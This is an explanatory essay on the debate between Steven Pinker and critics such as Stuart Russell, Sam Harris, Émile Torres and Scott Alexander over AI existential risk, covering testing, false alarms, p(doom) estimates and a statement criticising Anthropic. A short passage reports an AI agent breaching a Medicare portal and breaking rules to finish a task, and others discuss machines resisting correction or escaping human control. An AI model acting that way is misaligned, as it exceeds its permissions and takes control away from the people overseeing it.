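As another defence, Pinker said that engineers should "test the living daylights out of" any system before giving it control over anything. Russell agreed but doubted that testing would be enough. Intel had tried its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still missed an arithmetic bug. Engineers testing a superintelligence would have to check how it would affect the whole world, which is much harder than checking sums.

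Russell then gave an example of a deployed system with a bad goal. He had once argued with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who said that only someone extremely stupid would put the wrong objective into a powerful system and release it globally. Russell brought up click-through, which meant choosing posts by how likely people were to click on them. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the wrong objective, a reason he gave when Russell asked.

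The Facebook story weakens the claim that nobody would do such a thing. It also supports Pinker a little, since Facebook noticed the mistake and changed the objective. Whether people can correct a bad goal in time depends on how much power the system has and whether it resists.

Russell also borrowed an argument from the inventor Danny Hillis, who says the fossil fuel industry already behaves like a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective. The industry, he says, maximises profit, ignores the damage to the climate and has outwitted the rest of us. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the harm they do. His explanation fits Russell's argument rather well, since a harm that nobody pays for is much like something left out of a machine's objective.

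Near the end, Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community, and that researchers might need to be warned against building a super-optimiser. He supported anticipating how systems could fail and said his assessment of AI mostly agreed with Russell's. But he still thought that an AI turning humanity into guinea pigs for cancer research was too remote from real engineering to be a useful example, and that "existential" was the wrong word for ordinary safety concerns. Russell conceded that some fears in the existential-risk community required physically impossible powers of prediction.

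Pinker and Russell disagreed most about what people are building. Pinker expected tools for particular problems, which engineers would test and improve one at a time. Russell thought the field's standard method of giving a machine an objective and letting it optimise would become more dangerous as machines got better at optimising. He wanted researchers to replace the method, not just use it carefully.

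### AI agents in 2026

Some AI systems now work as agents, carrying out tasks on computers by themselves instead of just answering questions. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses a case in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurer. He thinks it shows that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse.

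Taking over the world would require much more than breaching one portal. A system would have to pursue a plan over a long period, gather resources and defeat people trying to stop it.

So Korman may be right about the danger today, but a mundane failure and a catastrophic one can have the same cause. If an agent will break rules to finish a task, how much harm it does depends largely on what it can do.

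In his 2019 essay, Pinker wrote that without human cooperation an AI bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". But people cooperate with an AI agent from the start by connecting it to other computers, because it can't do much for them otherwise.

Pinker could cite METR's finding of low risk in his favour, but he would also have to accept METR's reason for it. He expects AI to be safe because engineers will build it to be safe, whereas METR thinks today's models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough damage. The companies that make these models are working hard to make them more capable.

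## Whether the warnings are justified and useful

Pinker trusts engineers to find a machine's faults before anybody relies on it. In *Enlightenment Now* he treats AI as one more technology that people develop in small steps, test, and keep adjusting. If that's right, warnings about extinction are unnecessary. He also thinks they do damage.

### Engineers in a hurry

A lot of history supports Pinker. Flying became very safe because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. Some of those crashes killed hundreds of people, but the method worked because everyone else survived to learn from them. It will work for AI if the small failures come first and people act on them. If the first serious failure is a machine that can resist correction, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

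Harris doubted in his TED talk that engineers would have enough time to be careful. AI researchers kept reassuring people that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away, but he called this a non sequitur because making it safe might take longer. He borrowed Russell's comparison that people would feel more urgency if aliens sent word that they would land in 50 years than they do about AI.

The comparison makes Harris's case look slightly stronger than it is, because the aliens have told us that they are coming. It is also hard to make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. An engineer in 1900 could not have written useful rules for nuclear reactors. This is a reason to spend modestly at first and more as the technology develops, and by 2026 it had developed considerably.

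Harris also expects competition to make AI developers less careful. Companies and governments that think they are in a race will probably do the easier thing first, and building a powerful machine is easier than building one that is also safe. Suppose that hurrying raises a company's chance of winning a $100 billion market from 20% to 50%, and raises the chance of a world-ending accident by one percentage point. The company gains $30 billion on average. If it is worth $100 billion, the extra risk costs it only $1 billion on average, because it can't lose more than it is worth and nearly all of the risk falls on other people.

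The company's managers would die in the accident too, so money isn't their only consideration. But each may believe that a rival would be even more careless, which makes hurrying seem like the responsible choice. Sam Harris was still worried about this race in his April 2026 episode with Tristan Harris.

In his conversation with Russell, Pinker gave a car with brakes and a catalytic converter as an example of a sensibly designed machine. American car makers fitted catalytic converters in the 1970s because Congress forced them to clean up their exhaust. So the engineering argument works better if it includes regulators, who seldom act until somebody has warned them.

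### False alarms

Pinker's main example of a false alarm is Y2K. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts feared that these programs would mistake 2000 for 1900 and crash. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand at midnight and phoned his family to say that nothing had happened. He compares the programmers who took the credit to a salesman of elephant repellent, because many countries and small businesses had not prepared and had no trouble either.

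Those unprepared places make a rough control group, so this is better evidence than most anecdotes. The comparison is rough because a small firm that did nothing may have been running software its supplier had already fixed.

Phil Torres, a scholar of existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, examined part of Pinker's chapter paragraph by paragraph in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Torres points out that Pinker's own source on Y2K, an article in *The New York Times*, described some of the concerns as legitimate. Pinker doesn't mention this, or the article's statement that the work on Y2K helped the financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

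Other alarms were right. Scientists warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out.

Predictions of extinction have another problem, which Torres calls an observation selection effect. Every one that anyone has checked was false, but this would be true however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to check a correct one.

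Pinker may soon have a new example. In his November essay, he noted that 2027 was about six weeks away and that *AI 2027* had named it as the modal (single most likely) year, though he acknowledged that the forecasters' medians were somewhat later. In the passage he quotes from their story, the machine kills everyone in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the forecast without refuting it.

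Pinker's more serious charge is that false alarms can cause disasters. One of his examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew support from the fear that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Harris's worry about desperate governments is very similar, so the two could agree here. It is dangerous to tell a president that whoever builds superintelligence first will win the world, and Harris comes close to saying this when he claims that a six-month lead is worth 500,000 years.

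### Fatalism and distraction

Pinker also thinks constant talk of doom makes people give up. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked grim and so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

Torres answers that fear can also move people to act, citing Torres's own career. One career is weak evidence, but the survey isn't much better. People who already keep to themselves may be quicker to expect the worst, so their pessimism may not have caused their withdrawal. Someone can also look after their family and still vote for a party that wants to regulate AI. An experiment that gave warnings to some people at random, and then tracked what they did, would provide better evidence.

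Pinker concedes in the same chapter that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Fatalism is therefore a reason to warn people carefully, and perhaps to give them something to do, but not a reason to think the danger is small.

Pinker also argues that people can't worry about everything, and that adding exotic scenarios to a list that includes nuclear war and climate change makes the real threats seem less urgent. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, made a similar argument about AI's own dangers in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that AI was already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things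 worse. He still valued Coxon's account of what people inside the companies were thinking.

Attention to one danger can crowd out attention to another, but research into why AI agents break rules should help with both everyday and exotic harms.

The 2018 blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* argued that safety advocates very much wanted to avoid doom-mongering. They shared Pinker's belief in progress and hoped to minimise a small chance that humanity would "screw up". By 2026, some prominent people no longer thought the chance was small.

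### Eighty million expected deaths

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pinker says Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and remarks that this makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates more than 10% within a decade. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes Hubinger's figure and suggests that people who find the question too complicated "just make up a number".

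Much smaller numbers are enough to cause concern. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing them all comes to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths,

or roughly the toll of the Second World War. This is an average over possible futures. In 99 out of 100 of them AI doesn't kill everyone, and in the remaining one it does. Pinker's critics conclude that he can't dismiss a disaster just by showing that it is unlikely. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

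The calculation also weakens Pinker's complaint, quoted by Marginal Revolution in 2023, about people who stack one dubious assumption on another. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all five happen is about 3%, which still means 250 million expected deaths. Pinker's complaint would be reassuring only if at least one of the assumptions were close to impossible.

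Pinker's better reply is that the 1% has no basis. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the extinctions, so in *Enlightenment Now* he says such a probability reflects the assessor's subjective confidence. A more optimistic assessor might say 0.0001%, and the same calculation would give 8,000 expected deaths. The multiplication adds no knowledge because the result depends on the probability the assessor chose. In November 2026 Pinker described Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points", and Robbins awards him a point for the phrase.

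Pinker thinks these moods are too gloomy, because people overestimate dangers that are vivid or easy to imagine. His footnote for this claim cites pages of *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, but Torres checked them and found that they mention neither of the biases Pinker names. Torres also lists biases that lead people to underestimate danger, such as overconfidence.

Pinker is right that nobody can check a p(doom). A weather forecaster who says "10%" can check whether it rained on about ten out of a hundred such days. In September Pinker told Alexander that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. We can test forecasters on nearer questions. Alexander predicted how far language models would improve better than Pinker did, which is some reason to trust his judgement about AI, but a model's ability to count trophies on a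 table is very different from an ability to kill everyone.

Still, people have to make decisions without a reliable estimate of the risk, and refusing to estimate it doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cause 600,000 deaths because new medicines arrived late, and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is *p*, the delay saves *p* × 0.1 × 8 billion expected lives, which exceeds 600,000 if *p* is above 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300. Anyone who opposes the delay on these terms is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if they refuse to name a figure. The other inputs are as invented as any estimate of *p*, so this is not an argument for an actual delay.

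### What AI researchers think

One response to invented probabilities is to collect estimates from many people. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% thought safety research should have higher priority.

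Alexander uses the survey to answer people who suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to boost their stocks. It is a good answer, since most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The survey also means Pinker can no longer say, as he did in 2019, that most AI researchers dismiss the existential threat.

The survey can't establish that the risk is 10%. These researchers know how to build AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting what a superintelligence would do, and none of them has seen one. The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so some of them may think extinction much less likely. Ten per cent is also the sort of round number people choose when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Averaging 1,580 guesses reduces the effect of individual errors, but it won't remove a mistake that most of the researchers share.

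### The quarrel over the chapter

Torres also accused Pinker of misusing quotations. In one example, Pinker quotes "the engineer Eric Zencey" as writing that "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking", because people who believe they are living in the last days feel that their lives have historical meaning. Pinker took the quotation from a 2015 article in the magazine *Reason*. Torres traced it to a 1988 essay in which Zencey, a political economist, looked back on his own hope that a better society would follow the collapse of industrial civilisation. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", and that he was tired of people using it to suggest that he denied an ecological apocalypse.

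Pinker replied in 2019 that he had quoted Zencey only on how seductive such thinking is, and had never claimed that Zencey considered the fears groundless. He is right about the wording and about what the quoted sentence means. But he put it straight after a passage about doomsday cults and men with sandwich boards, so few readers would guess that Zencey himself expected an ecological disaster.

Torres's complaint about Stuart Russell matters more. Pinker had included Russell in a list of AI researchers who dismissed the existential threat, and Torres objected that Russell plainly worried about badly designed AI. Pinker answered that in the same article Russell had seen "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways people would manage the risks. But thinking a risk can be managed doesn't mean denying that it exists. Russell was hopeful because he expected people to take the problem seriously,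 so Pinker's list gave readers the wrong idea of his view.

Torres's charge that Pinker attacks straw men is also partly fair. Many scholars of existential risk are enthusiastic about technology and already treat the dangers as problems to solve, as Pinker advises.

Pinker's 2019 reply included a jibe that his book posed an existential threat to Torres's career. Seven years later he reminded Alexander that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person", a distinction he had not observed in his jibe at Torres.

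The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier than Torres. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), he says that he loved Pinker's earlier books but found the chapter "jam-packed with bad scholarship". The two had been on a panel in Brussels in October 2017, a few months before *Enlightenment Now* came out. Häggström had just explained the difference between a machine's final and instrumental goals when, he says, Pinker made an error that the explanation was meant to prevent. Häggström isn't independent of Torres, since they had written a paper together, but his account of the panel is first-hand.

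Other readers were kinder. Aaronson has a lot of praise for the book in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now* and says the worst factual error he found was the misspelling of his surname in the preface. In the forum thread *critique of existential threats chapter in enlightenment now*, one commenter called the chapter "an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book" and wanted a more temperate critique than Torres's. In another thread, *enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a disappointed reader hoped Harris would push back on Pinker's view.

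### Pinker signs a statement

The subtitle of Pinker's September 2026 letter reads "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." In the letter, Pinker stands by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". Robbins has Ayn Rand say that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

On 18 November Pinker appeared first on the list of signatories to *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement was aimed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was about to sell shares to the public. According to a press release from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that also signed, the coalition was rare (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). It included Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos,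 who wants AI development to go faster. Marcus and Torres also signed.

The signatories point out that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control and put great power in few hands, yet is hurrying to be the first to make it. They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

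By signing, Pinker has endorsed the view that a leading AI company is behaving recklessly and has broken promises about safety. His signature doesn't commit him to a forecast of extinction, or even to the idea that a machine could escape human control, because the statement attributes that warning to Anthropic. Someone who thinks the warning is nonsense could still sign because they think that a company that believes the warning shouldn't be racing, or that no company should have so much power.

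Pinker's signature is harder to reconcile with his trust in AI developers. Harris predicted that developers would weaken their safety pledges during a race, and such weakening counts against the idea that they will be careful without outside pressure. Pinker could reply that public criticism and regulation help make any technology safe, as they did for cars. In that case he accepts that outsiders sometimes need to raise the alarm, and objects mainly to alarms about extinction. He evidently saw no conflict, since his long essay against Alexander's forecasts came out five days after the statement.
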